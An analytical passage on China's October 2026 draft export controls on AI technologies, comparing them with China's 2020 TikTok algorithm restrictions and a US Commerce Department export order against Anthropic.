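China combines trade and security aims most clearly in the export controls its commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that companies or researchers have already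 made public, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

The ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The exemptions make the draft a weak defence against misuse, since a foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its maker's website. The exemptions make more sense if officials mainly want to keep valuable know-how from rivals while Chinese companies go on selling AI services abroad. The rules on open-source exports could matter more for safety, because a licence would give officials a chance to stop the release of a dangerous model before anyone could download it.

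China has used this kind of control for bargaining before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China's commerce and science ministries added recommendation algorithms to a list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the technology that made the app valuable. The 2026 draft could give the government similar influence over a Chinese AI developer that wanted to move abroad or sell itself to an American company.

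The list is still a draft, but until the final version applies, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry can still change the list, and companies that depend on foreign customers have a strong reason to ask for changes. Outsiders may see the changes but probably won't see the arguments behind them.

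The American Commerce Department had used export law against Anthropic four months earlier, also citing security. Its order was harsher because it barred foreigners from using two models, while the Chinese draft would not restrict online access. But both governments acted through a department that promotes trade and relied on powers that cover only exports.
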